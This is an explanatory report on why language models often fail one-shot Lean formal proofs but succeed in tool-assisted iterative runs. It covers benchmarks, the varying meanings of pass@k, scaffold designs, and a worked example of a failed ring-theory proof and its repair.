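# Single attempts and tool-assisted runs: why language models fail short formal proofs at first and then succeed

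## What is a formal proof task, and what counts as one attempt?

A formal proof is a mathematical argument written in a programming language, with enough detail for a computer to check every step. Lean is one such language, popular with mathematicians and people who build AI provers. It is also a *proof assistant*, which means that as someone writes an argument, Lean tracks what remains to be proved and reports any step that fails.

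Lean proofs are text, so a language model can write them. A model often fails when it has one chance to write a whole proof, but the same model often succeeds when it can run Lean on its drafts, look up theorems and revise. Measuring that difference requires defining the task and what counts as one attempt, because researchers count attempts differently.

### A theorem and its proof

Stoskopf (2026), in *From Chatbot to Proof Agent*, a lecture to a summer school on proof assistants, gives a small theorem that differs from this one only in its names:

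```lean
import Mathlib

theorem product_bound (x y : ℝ)
    (h : x ^ 2 + y ^ 2 = 2) :
    x * y ≤ 1 := by
  nlinarith [sq_nonneg (x - y)]
```

In words: if the squares of two real numbers add up to 2, then their product is at most 1. Line by line:

- `import Mathlib` loads Mathlib, Lean's shared library of definitions and proved theorems. It has more than 1.5 million lines, by Stoskopf's figure, and it changes constantly, so a proof that works with one version may break with the next.
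- `theorem product_bound (x y : ℝ)` names the theorem and introduces x and y as real numbers.
- `(h : x ^ 2 + y ^ 2 = 2)` is the hypothesis, i.e. what the proof may assume. The label `h` lets later lines refer to it.
- `x * y ≤ 1 := by` contains the claim. The statement ends at `:=` and the proof begins there; `by` means that tactics will follow.
- `nlinarith [sq_nonneg (x - y)]` is the entire proof.

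A *tactic* is a command that transforms or closes the current goal. The tactic `nlinarith` tries to derive an inequality by adding and multiplying available facts. Whoever writes the Lean proof can supply another fact in square brackets, here that (x − y)² is not negative, which follows from Mathlib's theorem `sq_nonneg`. The tactic then does the algebra. On paper, the same argument is that since (x − y)² is at least 0, 2xy is at most x² + y², which is 2, so xy is at most 1.

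Just before that tactic runs, Lean displays the following:

```
x y : ℝ
h : x ^ 2 + y ^ 2 = 2
⊢ x * y ≤ 1
```

This is the *proof state*. It lists the available hypotheses and, after the symbol ⊢, the goal still to prove. Here one tactic closes the only goal. In a longer proof, each tactic changes the state, for example by rewriting the goal or splitting it into several, which Lean then lists with the main goal first. A line that begins with `have` states and proves an intermediate claim that later steps can use. When a step fails, Lean returns an error message, which might report bad syntax, a type mismatch (such as a real number where Lean requires a natural number), a tactic that made no progress, or a timeout.

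The *kernel*, a small core program that only checks finished proofs, determines whether a proof passes. The Lean Language Reference, the official manual, explains that tactics build a "proof term", a complete record of the argument in Lean's underlying logic, which the kernel accepts or rejects. A bug in a tactic can therefore produce a confusing error message, but it cannot make Lean accept a false theorem. One bad line makes the whole proof fail, even if the proof is 500 lines long.

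Lean also has a placeholder for missing proofs, `sorry`. If `sorry` replaced the last line of the file above, the file would still compile, with a warning, but the theorem would be unproved. Lean fills the gap with an axiom (a statement assumed without proof) called `sorryAx`. The gap is easy to miss if it is in a lemma that the theorem uses, so the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends the command `#print axioms`, which lists every axiom a theorem depends on.

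When the kernel accepts a proof, it establishes the formal statement, which may not be the statement someone intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post, illustrates this with a plausible rendering of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and any n of at least 3. The statement compiles, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample and no proof of it can compile. The kernel can also have bugs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), a release note from July, describes a fix for one that let a malicious program get a proof of anything accepted. An evaluator has to guard against both problems, but a yes-or-no check by machine is still a much cleaner signal than a human or a model grading an argument in English.

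A typical benchmark task is a file like the one above with `sorry` where the proof should be, and the model has to fill the hole. Four benchmarks of this kind come up repeatedly in research on models:

- miniF2F has 488 problems in the style of high-school contests and olympiads, with versions for several proof assistants.
- *PutnamBench* consists of hand-made formal versions of problems from the Putnam, North America's main undergraduate competition, 672 of them in Lean by Stoskopf's August 2026 count.
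- Lean-IMO-Bench, which Kung, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, introduced, has 60 problems that range up to the hardest level of the International Mathematical Olympiad.
- ProofBench, the subject of Ravi, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *FormalProofBench*, covers advanced undergraduate and graduate mathematics from textbooks and qualifying exams, and pairs each Lean statement with an English one.

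### Short in what sense?

The statement of the theorem about x and y, its proof on paper and its Lean proof each take a few lines at most. Other theorems are often short in one of these forms and long in another.

A Lean proof is sometimes shorter than the informal one. To show that 13²⁰²¹ ends in the digit 3, a person would notice that the last digits of the powers of 13 repeat in the cycle 3, 9, 7, 1, and that 2021 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Stoskopf's Lean proof is one word, `norm_num`, which is a tactic for arithmetic.

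A proof that is short on paper can be much longer in Lean. A sample task in *ProofBench* (2026), Vals AI's leaderboard page for its benchmark, is to find a bounded continuous function on the positive numbers that tends to 0 at infinity but belongs to no Lᵖ space, which means that no positive power of its absolute value has a finite integral. The Lean statement takes five lines, and the proof on paper takes about as many. Let f(x) = 1/log(x + 2). The logarithm grows more slowly than any positive power of x, so any given positive power of f eventually stays above some constant multiple of 1/x, which has an infinite integral. The accepted Lean proof has 66 lines. Many of them prove facts that a reader of the paper version would take for granted, such as that log 2 is positive, that x + 2 is never zero on the interval, and that a function with a finite integral over an interval also has one over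 any smaller interval inside it.

The ratio can be much larger for competition problems. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) discusses Lean proofs that the company's AI prover found for all twelve problems from the 2025 Putnam. Problem A5 asks which patterns of rises and falls occur in the largest number of permutations of 1, …, n. The main idea is to cut the permutation at its largest or smallest element and treat the two sides separately. Axiom's mathematicians could sketch this in a couple of paragraphs, but the Lean proof has 2,054 lines. In problem B2, a lemma that a human would regard as a simple check that something is positive took over 60 lines. The shortest of the twelve proofs has 340 lines, according to Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*. Xena reports that Anthropic's AI-generated formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem took 13 million lines, though the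 theorem's statement fits in two lines of Lean.

These counts are upper bounds. Axiom acknowledges that nobody has pruned the A5 file, and Stoskopf cites a machine-written Putnam proof that the program ProofOptimizer cut from 1,097 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) to 76. Some of the length comes from clumsy writing and some from having to spell everything out. Either way, a short statement is a poor guide to how much Lean a model has to get right.

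### What counts as one attempt

In a *single-shot* test, the model receives the statement and writes one complete proof, without tools or error messages, and Lean checks it once. The model may still reason at length before answering. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (Requena, Letson and colleagues, 2026) allowed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 up to 10,000 tokens of reasoning in its single-shot test. While reasoning, a model can draft proofs and revise or discard them, but it can't check whether Lean would accept any of them.

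*Resampling* means asking the model again without showing it its earlier failed attempts. The usual measure is *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. Pass@1 is the ordinary success rate. How fast the score should rise with k depends on how much the problems differ in difficulty. Taking the best of k attempts is legitimate in formal mathematics, unlike in many other fields, because the kernel can pick out a correct proof from many wrong ones without human judgement.

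In *iterative refinement*, the model writes a proof, Lean returns *compiler feedback* (the errors and the goals still open), and the model revises the proof instead of starting over. One round is a *turn*. A *run* is the whole sequence, from when the model receives the problem until it has an accepted proof or has used up its budget. Kung and colleagues call a run a "rollout". A turn has no standard size. Gupta, Limperg and Ghai's *Tool-Assisted Multi-Turn Theorem Proving with LLMs* counts one version of the proof and Lean's response to it as a turn, while a single turn in ProofBench may contain several searches and test compilations.

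Pass@k is harder to interpret when k counts whole runs instead of single model outputs. In *Anthropic in IMO/Putnam/PutnamBench/Erdos ?* (Xue, 2026), a thread on the Lean community's chat forum, Jason Rute traced how the meaning of k changed. The measure came from research on code generation, where k counted separate outputs of one model. Researchers who built tree-search provers then used it to count whole searches, each with perhaps thousands of model calls. It went back to counting single outputs when models began to write whole proofs directly, then changed again when agents arrived. Some researchers now write pass@64\*1000, which Thomas Zhu, in the same thread, reads as at most 64 runs with at most 1,000 model calls in each. Others report only the number of runs. Rute gives the example of Hilbert and AlephProver, two expensive provers with similar designs but wildly different values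 of k on the PutnamBench leaderboard.

So "pass@1" can label very different amounts of work:

| Source | Label | What the label covers, per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Requena and colleagues, bare model | pass@1 | one proof, after up to 10,000 tokens of reasoning |
| Requena and colleagues, full system | @1 | one run of up to 50 rounds of proposing and compiling, with memory and search |
| Kung and colleagues, one-shot | Pass@128 | 128 independent proofs |
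| Kung and colleagues, iterative | Pass@1 | one proof and up to 20 revisions |
| Gupta and colleagues | 8 turns×pass@4 | four independent runs of up to eight turns |
| Vals AI | accuracy | one run of up to 40 turns, with one submission |

Requena and colleagues use "@1" in both senses in one column of a table. On LeanCat, a benchmark of category theory, one "@1" figure is for Claude Opus 4.5 alone, and another, a few rows below, is for a 50-round run with the same model. The second figure is about seven times the first. They explain the distinction in the text, but a reader who sees only the leaderboard will not see that explanation.

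Gupta and colleagues count every generated proof when they compare 32 separate attempts with four runs of eight turns. This is fairer, but it still does not quite measure effort. Their model reasons at length in its first turn, when it plans the proof, and more briefly in later turns, so the 32 separate attempts produce more output than the four runs. Rute similarly notes that some models reason for many more tokens per answer than others, so the same value of k takes different amounts of time and money from one model to another.

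### The loop around the model

A *scaffold*, or harness, is the program that turns a model into an iterative prover. Stoskopf points out that a model retains nothing from one call to the next. Its only input is what the scaffold sends, so the scaffold has to store the failed drafts, run Lean and determine when to stop.

AxProverBase, the deliberately simple scaffold that Requena and colleagues built, works as follows:

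1. The model receives the theorem, along with notes on earlier attempts, and may make one round of searches in Mathlib or on the web.
2. It proposes a complete piece of Lean code.
3. Lean compiles the code. If there are errors, they go back to the model. If the code compiles but contains `sorry`, the scaffold reports the proof state at each gap, so an unfinished proof can serve as a starting point for the next round.
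4. If the code compiles without gaps or extra axioms, a second model checks that the theorem is still the original one and that the proof contains no trick.
5. After a failure the model updates its notes, and the loop begins again, up to 50 times.

ProofBench lets the model under test decide how to use its 40 turns. In each turn, the model can search Mathlib, run code and read the errors, or submit a proof. It can submit only once, and a correct proof that it never submits doesn't count. The final answer therefore gets a single check, as in a single-shot test, but the model may have compiled dozens of drafts by then.

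Human Lean users work in much the same way. *Tactics*, a chapter of an older Lean tutorial, describes tactic proofs as suited to an incremental style in which the user breaks a proof up and deals with one goal at a time. Gupta and colleagues note that for anything complicated, people first outline the intermediate lemmas and then prove them. In Lean, the outline can be a file with `sorry` in place of each missing proof, which the compiler can check for consistency before anyone proves the lemmas. Large projects also plan outside Lean. The formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem that mathematicians began before Anthropic's uses a "blueprint", a human-readable plan with links to the Lean code and a graph of which results depend on which. A single-shot test allows none of this, so the model has to do something that experienced Lean users seldom attempt.

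## How large is the gap between one attempt and a run with tools?

Models tested both ways on Lean problems have usually proved few or none of them in single attempts and more than half with tools. The size of the gap depends on the problems, the scaffold and how many tries each method gets.

Kung and colleagues ran Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on competition problems with and without their scaffold LEAP. *LeanCat* (2025), which introduced the category theory benchmark, gives single-attempt scores for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and Requena and colleagues later used AxProverBase to run that model on the same problems. In *AutoformBench* (2026), Arnal, Rammal and colleagues tested two models from the summer of 2026 on theorems from advanced textbooks and lecture notes. In *AIProver* (2026), Jana, Hoang and colleagues set a somewhat different task, in which the model has to write the Lean statement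 as well as the proof.

| Source | Model | Problems | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kung and colleagues, June 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Putnam 2025 (12) | 0%, best of 128 attempts | 100%, best of two runs |
| Same | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Lean-IMO-Bench Basic (30) | 20.0%, best of 128 | 83.3%, best of two runs |
| Same | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Lean-IMO-Bench Advanced (30) | 3.3%, best of 128 | 56.7%, best of two runs |
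| *LeanCat*, December 2025; Requena and colleagues, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | LeanCat (100) | 8.25%, one attempt | 59.0%, one run of up to 50 rounds |
| Arnal and colleagues, November 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | AutoformBench tasks with one gap (230) | 2.6%, one attempt | 70.9%, one run of up to $200 |
| Same | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Same 230 | 1.3%, one attempt | 64.3%, one run of up to $200 |
| Jana and colleagues, October 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Statement and proof (771) | 25.2%, best of four | 34.1%, best of four runs |
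| Same | Claude Opus 5 | Same 771 | 23.0%, best of four | 41.9%, best of four runs |

The "best of" figures are pass@k scores. In the last column, k counts whole runs.

### Competition problems

In LEAP, the model drafts an argument in English, translates it into Lean and repairs the result using Lean's error messages. If that fails, it splits the theorem into lemmas and works on those. LEAP stores proved lemmas for later use. Without LEAP, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 128 independent attempts at each problem.

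The model made 128 attempts at each of the twelve problems on the 2025 Putnam, and Lean rejected all 1,536. Inside LEAP, the same model proved all twelve. The quickest proof took 13 minutes and about 140,000 tokens. The slowest, A5, took 122 minutes and about 10 million tokens, and LEAP needed both of its runs to prove it. A run like that uses far more computation than one attempt, but not obviously more than 128 attempts.

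On Lean-IMO-Bench, LEAP raised the number of solved problems from 6 to 25 out of 30 in the Basic set and from 1 to 17 out of 30 in the Advanced set. The bare model's totals overstate what it achieves in one attempt, because it had 128 attempts at each problem. An average attempt succeeded 4.6% of the time on the Basic set and 0.2% on the Advanced set. LEAP's totals are the best of two runs, so they also slightly overstate what one run achieves. On the Basic set, the gap is therefore between about 5% for a single attempt by the bare model and at most 83% for a single LEAP run.

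Some of this gap is due to LEAP in particular rather than to tools in general. Kung and colleagues also ran Gemini 3.1 Pro in a version of Numina-Lean-Agent, a rival scaffold, and it solved 43.3% of the Basic set and 23.3% of the Advanced set, well above the bare model and well below LEAP. The comparison may be a bit unfair to the rival, since LEAP's developers ran it and had to adapt a scaffold designed around Claude Opus 4.5. In its usual configuration, with Claude Opus 4.5 doing the work and Gemini 3.1 Pro as a discussion partner, Numina-Lean-Agent reached 76.7% and 43.3%. Still, a claim like "this model scores 83% with tools" is incomplete without the name of the scaffold.

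*Numina-Lean-Agent* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proved the whole 2025 Putnam in January, before LEAP did, using Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent. The budget was about $50 for most problems, $300 for B6 and $1,000 for A5, which took 34 hours. The result supports the claim that a general-purpose model can prove these problems in a good scaffold. It doesn't cleanly measure how much tools improved Claude's performance, because Gemini 3 Pro also wrote and checked informal proofs, and GPT-5.2 supplied a hint for the central lemma of A5.

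### Category theory

The LeanCat figures, 8.25% and 59%, come from two research teams whose setups differed in more than the tools. Requena and colleagues allowed 32,000 tokens of reasoning per proposal. They also left out the English descriptions that accompany LeanCat's formal statements, which probably made the task harder, if it had any effect.

Different prompts seem unlikely to explain a gap of 50 percentage points, partly because the single attempts failed on nearly all the harder problems. Given four attempts per problem, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 55% of the problems that *LeanCat* rates Easy, 2.5% of the Medium ones and none of the High ones, for 12% overall. A better prompt might rescue some near misses among the Easy problems, but reaching 59% would require solving many of the harder ones too.

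There are also two comparisons that each come from a single paper. LeanCat tested Gemini 3 Pro with its own scaffold, LeanBridge, and the model solved 3.25% of problems in one attempt and 20% in the scaffold with search. Requena and colleagues gave four models from Anthropic and Google 20 single attempts at each of 100 random PutnamBench problems, and all four solved around 5%. AxProverBase with Claude Opus 4.5 solved 54.7% of the full benchmark in one run per problem, although with a larger reasoning budget. So the finding in LeanCat that models solve more problems with tools is solid, and a large gap is normal for models of that period, but the sevenfold ratio is only approximate.

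This kind of run was fairly affordable even then. AxProverBase cost an average of $12.60 per problem across all its reported benchmarks, including the problems it failed.

### The newest direct comparison

For AutoformBench, Arnal and colleagues chose theorems whose proofs need material that Mathlib lacks. The theorems come from 24 advanced sources, in fields from algebraic geometry to probability. Human experts wrote the Lean statements, and the model also receives the source's proof in ordinary mathematical prose.

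In 230 of the 341 tasks, the file has a single `sorry` to replace. The team gave two models all the material for each of these tasks in one request and checked the single answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, proved 6 theorems, and Gemini 3.7 Flash, released in August, proved 3. When the same models could edit files, search Mathlib and run Lean, with a cap of $200 per problem, GPT-5.6 Sol proved 163 and Gemini 3.7 Flash proved 148.

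This is the cleanest comparison in the table because one team ran both sides with the same tasks, reasoning settings and grader, and gave each side one try. Luck plays little part in the tool runs. When the team ran each model three times on a sample of 72 tasks, 69 tasks had the same result all three times.

The nine single-attempt successes were all on easy tasks. With tools, all nine models in the wider study solved all of them. GPT-5.6 Sol needed a median of 19 turns for the six tasks it had proved in one attempt, compared with 102 for a typical success on the 230 tasks.

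Extra turns help little if the model can't run Lean during them. On the sample of 72 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 43 or 44 with the full set of tools. With the same loop but without the two tools that execute Lean code, it solved 4. Gemini 3.7 Flash solved between 36 and 38 with the full set and 1 without those two tools.

The main limitation is that these proofs are long in Lean. For the tasks with one `sorry`, the proofs by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a median length of about 270 lines, including supporting lemmas and definitions. We can't infer from a score of 2.6% on such tasks how often GPT-5.6 Sol would get a 20-line proof right on the first attempt, and the rate could be much higher.

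### A smaller gap when the model also writes the statement

Jana and colleagues gave models a theorem and its proof in ordinary mathematical language and asked them to write both in Lean. Of the 771 theorems, 700 came from the library of Mizar, an older proof assistant, and the rest from a textbook on bounded arithmetic. An attempt succeeds if the proof is complete, Lean accepts it, and two language models judge that the Lean statement means the same as the original.

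Here, general-purpose coding agents helped much less. Claude Opus 5 rose from 23.0% to 41.9% in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 25.2% to 34.1% in OpenAI's Codex. The older GPT-5.5 fell from 25.0% to 22.8%.

The likely reason is that Lean can't detect the most common failure on this task. Without tools, Claude Opus 5 produced files that compiled for 89.4% of the theorems but had the right statement for only 23.1%. If a model proves the wrong theorem correctly, Lean returns no error and the model has nothing to repair. The score rose more, to 79.8%, when Claude Code could call on AIProver, a Lean specialist that Jana's team had trained partly on whether its statements matched the originals.

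So the very large gaps come from tasks where someone else has already written a correct statement. Most Lean benchmarks consist of such tasks, but they don't cover everything people mean by "formalizing mathematics".

### ProofBench and the missing half of the comparison

For the strongest models of late 2026, only results from tool-assisted runs are available, and many of them come from ProofBench. Models work on its 100 private problems in the 40-turn loop described earlier, with a single submission and no internet access. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, notes that each model appears once, at a reasoning setting chosen by Vals AI.

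Four entrants have a perfect score on the October 29, 2026 leaderboard: Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and AlephProver, a specialised system from Logical Intelligence. Four other models, including GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, missed one problem each. The cheapest perfect score cost 56 cents per problem, and GPT-6.1 Sol reached 99% for 23 cents.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model that proved the whole Putnam inside LEAP, solved only 26%. Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 58% and Gemini 4 Argon 99%. All three had the same tools and the same number of turns, so the rise from 26% to 99% comes from the models. Access to Lean and a search engine was evidently not enough for the earliest of them, at least in this simple loop. (Some of the low scores elsewhere on the board partly reflect models that ran out of turns without submitting anything.)

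In March 2026, Ravi and colleagues reported that the best model on ProofBench, Claude Opus 4.5, solved 33.5% of the problems in an earlier revision, which had 200. The top score seven months later is about three times as high, but Vals AI warns that scores from earlier revisions are not comparable with the present ones. The change from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 4 Argon is safer evidence, because both scores come from the same board.

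The perfect scores also have limits. The difference between 99% and 100% is one problem in one run. AlephProver ran on its developer's own infrastructure and could use separate helper lemmas, while the general-purpose models had to fit everything into one proof. It scored 99% with a cap of $75 per problem and reached 100% only after Vals AI raised the cap to $500, with the additional proof costing $113.

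ProofBench has no single-attempt condition, so it doesn't show what the same models would score in one attempt. A search in early December 2026 found no single-attempt Lean scores for the GPT-6 family, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4 on any benchmark. Someone may have run the test, but on the available evidence the gap for the best current models is unmeasured. The 2.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and the year-old figures for Claude Opus 4.5 are not substitutes for the missing scores.

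The gap may have narrowed on easier problems. On the 129 AutoformBench tasks that all nine models solved, GPT-6 Astra typically needed about a quarter as many turns as the median model. Vals AI observes that Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 make far fewer tool calls than most models on its leaderboard, and tend to look up a specific lemma, confirm it in Lean and submit. If a model has less to repair, its first draft was presumably closer to correct. But a draft with one wrong lemma name still scores zero in a single-attempt test, so needing fewer turns need not mean scoring much higher on that test.

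### Where tools still leave failures

Olympiad geometry was the clearest weak spot in mid-2026. LEAP solved every algebra and number theory problem in Lean-IMO-Bench, but only one of six geometry problems in the Basic set and one of eight in the Advanced set. Its only other failures were six combinatorics problems in the Advanced set. None of the other systems that Kung and colleagues tested did better in geometry, and Gemini 3.1 Pro without tools solved none of the geometry problems in 128 attempts. The researchers attribute the poor geometry results to the difficulty of expressing olympiad geometry in Lean without a framework built for the purpose.

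LEAP did solve some geometry problems, though, in a brief follow-up where Claude Opus 4.5 did the work and Gemini 3.1 Pro acted as a discussion partner. This pair solved 90% of the Basic set, or 27 of its 30 problems. Only 24 of the 30 are outside geometry, so the pair must have solved at least three of the six geometry problems.

AutoformBench is harder and has results for newer models. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, solved 281 of the 341 tasks. The next best model, Claude Opus 5, solved 211. All nine models failed the same 59 tasks, even with a budget of $200 per task.

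These tasks are hard mostly because the model has to build theory before it can prove the theorem. Among Astra's 281 accepted solutions, 93% use extra lemmas and 73% introduce new definitions. This supporting material makes up about 94% of the code that the proofs depend on. The longest solution added 2,763 lines. Solutions also tended to be longer for tasks that fewer models could solve, with a correlation of −0.84 between Astra's line count and the number of successful models.

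Results also vary a lot by source. Astra solved all 25 tasks from a course on high-dimensional statistics, but only 11 of 27 from a course on elliptic curves. Arnal and colleagues found little sign that models specialise in particular fields. The same tasks are mostly hard for all the models. In the whole benchmark, Astra failed only one task that another model solved.

A run can fail even with a sound plan. Bézout's theorem concerns the number of points at which algebraic curves or their higher-dimensional analogues meet. In the team's standard loop, Claude Opus 5 wrote 442 lines towards a proof and stopped with the central algebra unfinished. In Claude Code, the same model added 1,740 lines and completed it. Across the benchmark, the model solved 211 tasks in one scaffold and 218 in the other, a much smaller difference than Gemini 3.1 Pro showed between Numina-Lean-Agent and LEAP. But in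 18 of the 20 tasks solved only in Claude Code, both runs had followed the same mathematical approach, and the standard loop had stopped too soon.

Of the 1,369 failed runs across all nine models, 1,327 ended because the model gave up, and only 42 because it used up its budget. The team's rules normally required a model to continue if it gave up before spending a tenth of its budget. This happened to Astra on 13 tasks, and it went on to prove 12 of them. Claude Opus 4.8 gave up early in 134 runs and failed all of them even after being sent back to work, so persistence alone isn't always enough. Still, Astra gave up with money left in 39 of its 60 failures, and it may well be able to prove some of those theorems.

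## Why does the first attempt at a short proof fail?

A first attempt at a Lean proof often fails even when the model has a correct argument. Every step has to be right, and the model has to reproduce the library's exact names and predict what each tactic will do without running it. But some first attempts fail because the mathematics is wrong or missing, and a failed proof doesn't always show which of these happened.

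### A failed attempt and its repair

Requena and colleagues published the complete record of one short run of AxProverBase with Claude Opus 4.5. The theorem is about rings and comes from FATE-M, an abstract algebra benchmark. A ring is a system with addition and multiplication where xy and yx may differ. The theorem is that if xy = −yx, then (x + y)² and (x − y)² both equal x² + y².

On paper this takes one line. Multiplying out (x + y)² gives x² + xy + yx + y², and the two middle terms cancel. The case of (x − y)² works the same way. Claude wrote this argument out correctly before it wrote any Lean. It also searched Mathlib, found nothing it could use, and proposed this proof, which appears here with different names for the theorem, variables and hypotheses:

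```lean
theorem squares_add {R : Type*} (x y : R) [Ring R]
    (hxy : x * y = - (y * x)) :
    (x + y) ^ 2 = x ^ 2 + y ^ 2 ∧ (x - y) ^ 2 = x ^ 2 + y ^ 2 := by
  have hsum : x * y + y * x = 0 := by
    rw [hxy]
    ring
  constructor
  · ring_nf
    rw [add_comm (x * y) (y * x), hsum]
    ring
  · ring_nf
    rw [add_comm (x * y) (y * x), hsum]
    ring
```

The `have` line states that xy + yx = 0, and `constructor` splits the goal into its two halves. In each half, `ring_nf` should multiply out the square. Then `rw` (short for "rewrite"), which replaces an expression with an equal one, should remove the middle terms.

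Lean reported three errors. The `ring` that should have finished the proof of `hsum` failed with the message "ring_nf made no progress on goal". Each of the two later `rw` lines failed because Lean "did not find an occurrence of the pattern" `x * y + y * x`. The goals displayed for those two lines still contained `(x + y) ^ 2` and `(x - y) ^ 2`, so `ring_nf` had not multiplied anything out.

All three errors occurred because Claude used `ring` and `ring_nf`, which are meant for commutative rings (where xy = yx), on a theorem that also covers noncommutative rings. Claude had handled this distinction correctly in its informal proof.

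The proof also contained a mistake that Lean never reached. The rewrite with `add_comm` turns xy + yx into yx + xy. The next rewrite uses `hsum`, which applies only to xy + yx, so it would have failed even if `ring_nf` had worked.

The errors went back to Claude with a set of notes, which explained the problem with `ring` and recommended expanding the squares by hand. Lean accepted the next version, which appears here with the same changes of name and with added comments (the lines that begin with `--`):

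```lean
theorem squares_add {R : Type*} (x y : R) [Ring R]
    (hxy : x * y = - (y * x)) :
    (x + y) ^ 2 = x ^ 2 + y ^ 2 ∧ (x - y) ^ 2 = x ^ 2 + y ^ 2 := by
  have hsum : x * y + y * x = 0 := by rw [hxy, neg_add_cancel]
  have hneg : -(x * y) + -(y * x) = 0 := by
    rw [← neg_add, hsum, neg_zero]
  constructor
  · rw [sq (x + y), sq x, sq y]
    -- multiply out the brackets
    rw [add_mul, mul_add, mul_add]
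    -- regroup, then cancel the middle terms
    rw [add_assoc, ← add_assoc (x * y), hsum, zero_add]
  · rw [sq (x - y), sq x, sq y]
    -- multiply out the brackets
    rw [sub_mul, mul_sub, mul_sub]
    -- turn each subtraction into adding a negative
    simp only [sub_eq_add_neg]
    rw [neg_add, neg_neg]
    -- regroup, then cancel the middle terms
    rw [add_assoc, ← add_assoc (-(x * y)), hneg, zero_add]
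```

Here `sq` replaces x² with x · x, and `add_mul` and `mul_add` multiply out the brackets. The lemma `add_assoc` moves brackets until xy and yx are next to each other, and `hsum` then replaces their sum with 0. The second half does the same with minus signs. The proof still follows the argument Claude started with on paper.

Requena and colleagues chose this case as an illustration because it is easy to follow and needed exactly one repair, so it is not a typical sample. The failed proof was also not quite a single-shot attempt, since Claude could search Mathlib beforehand and knew it would get more rounds.

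### One wrong step is enough

Lean rejects nearly correct proofs because a proof "either type-checks or it does not", as Ravi and colleagues put it. Longer proofs are therefore more likely to fail, since one wrong step is enough. Suppose a proof has 40 steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The whole proof is then right with probability 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. Now suppose the model gets one more try at any step that fails. A step stays wrong only if both tries fail, which has probability 0.05² = 0.0025, so the chance of a complete proof rises to 0.9975⁴⁰, or about 90%, even though the model is no more accurate on each try.

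A proof's length affects the chance of success as much as the model's skill does. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 40-step proof with probability 67%, but a 270-step proof with probability only 7%. GPT-6 Astra's proofs on AutoformBench had a median length of about 270 lines. A line is not the same as a step, but this length suggests why single attempts on that benchmark almost never succeeded.

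Nobody has measured the 95%, and the assumption of independence hides at least three things.

Errors come in clusters. Claude's three errors, for example, came from a single false belief about `ring`. Theorems also differ, and a model may be more accurate in one area than another. Suppose it gets 99% of steps right on half the theorems and 91% on the other half. The average is still 95%, but the model completes 67% of the 40-step proofs in the easier half and 2% in the harder half, or about 35% overall. The simple calculation can therefore greatly underestimate how often single attempts succeed.

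The formula can also be much too optimistic, especially about repair. If a proof has 39 routine steps that the model always gets right and one that it can't do at all, the model will fail however many times it tries. But because it gets 97.5% of the steps right on average, the formula predicts that it will succeed 36% of the time in one attempt and 98% of the time with a second try at each step.

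Finally, the calculation assumes that the failed step can be identified and that a second try at it is as likely to succeed as a fresh attempt. Experiments are needed to determine how far error messages make these assumptions true.

### Names and versions

A mathematician can justify a step by writing "by the distributive law". In Lean, the model has to name the right lemma, `add_mul` or `mul_add`, and give it the right arguments, and both the name and the arguments must match the version of Mathlib that the evaluator has installed.

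Requena and colleagues recorded the first error in every failed proof attempt. For Google's Gemini 3 Flash, 56% of these errors were bad imports, or imports of modules that Lean couldn't find. The figure was 33% for Gemini 3 Pro, 1.1% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. The Gemini models tended to import modules from older versions of Lean and Mathlib, and sometimes imported modules that had never existed, although the prompt stated the Lean version and the models could search the library.

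These percentages describe attempts inside AxProverBase's 50-round loop, so they are not failure rates for first attempts. Because imports come at the top of a file, a bad one also hides any other error below it. An evaluator could easily prevent some of these failures by supplying the line `import Mathlib` and forbidding other imports. A model that remembers an old Mathlib would then probably get some lemma names wrong instead.

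Bad imports can't be the main reason single attempts fail. If they were, the two Claude models should have done much better than the two Gemini models on Putnam problems without the scaffold, but all four did about equally badly.

Lemma names caused more trouble for Claude. When Opus 4.5 had compiler feedback but no library search, and could see only its latest attempt, the first error in 13% of its failed attempts was a name that didn't exist. Search and better memory reduced this. The algebra example shows a related problem. While preparing its second attempt, Claude wondered whether Mathlib had a tactic called `noncomm_ring` for this situation. Mathlib does have one, but Claude didn't check and built the proof from basic lemmas.

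A proof can also fail when the model produces the right lemma name but uses the lemma incorrectly. Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026) show an example from *MathAdv*, a benchmark of undergraduate and graduate mathematics, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 attempted a problem about a group with 15 elements. The proof needed the fact that x¹⁵ = 1, and the model correctly named the lemma `pow_card_eq_one`. But it wrote `pow_card_eq_one x`, and this lemma doesn't accept x as an explicit argument because Lean infers it from the context. Lean rejected the step with the error "function expected".

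### Predicting the proof state

Someone who writes a proof in an editor sees the new goal after every tactic. A model making a single attempt has to predict each goal, and one wrong prediction can make the later tactics fail. In the algebra example, the model wrote the `rw` lines for a goal it expected `ring_nf` to produce, but `ring_nf` didn't produce it.

A short proof can fail because of a detail as small as where the brackets are. On paper, x² + xy + yx + y² needs no brackets, but in Lean, multiplying out (x + y)(x + y) produces (x² + xy) + (yx + y²). `hsum` can't then replace xy + yx with 0, because the two terms are in different brackets. Claude spent much of its reasoning before the second attempt tracking where the brackets would be after each rewrite, whereas a human user would just look at the expression Lean displays.

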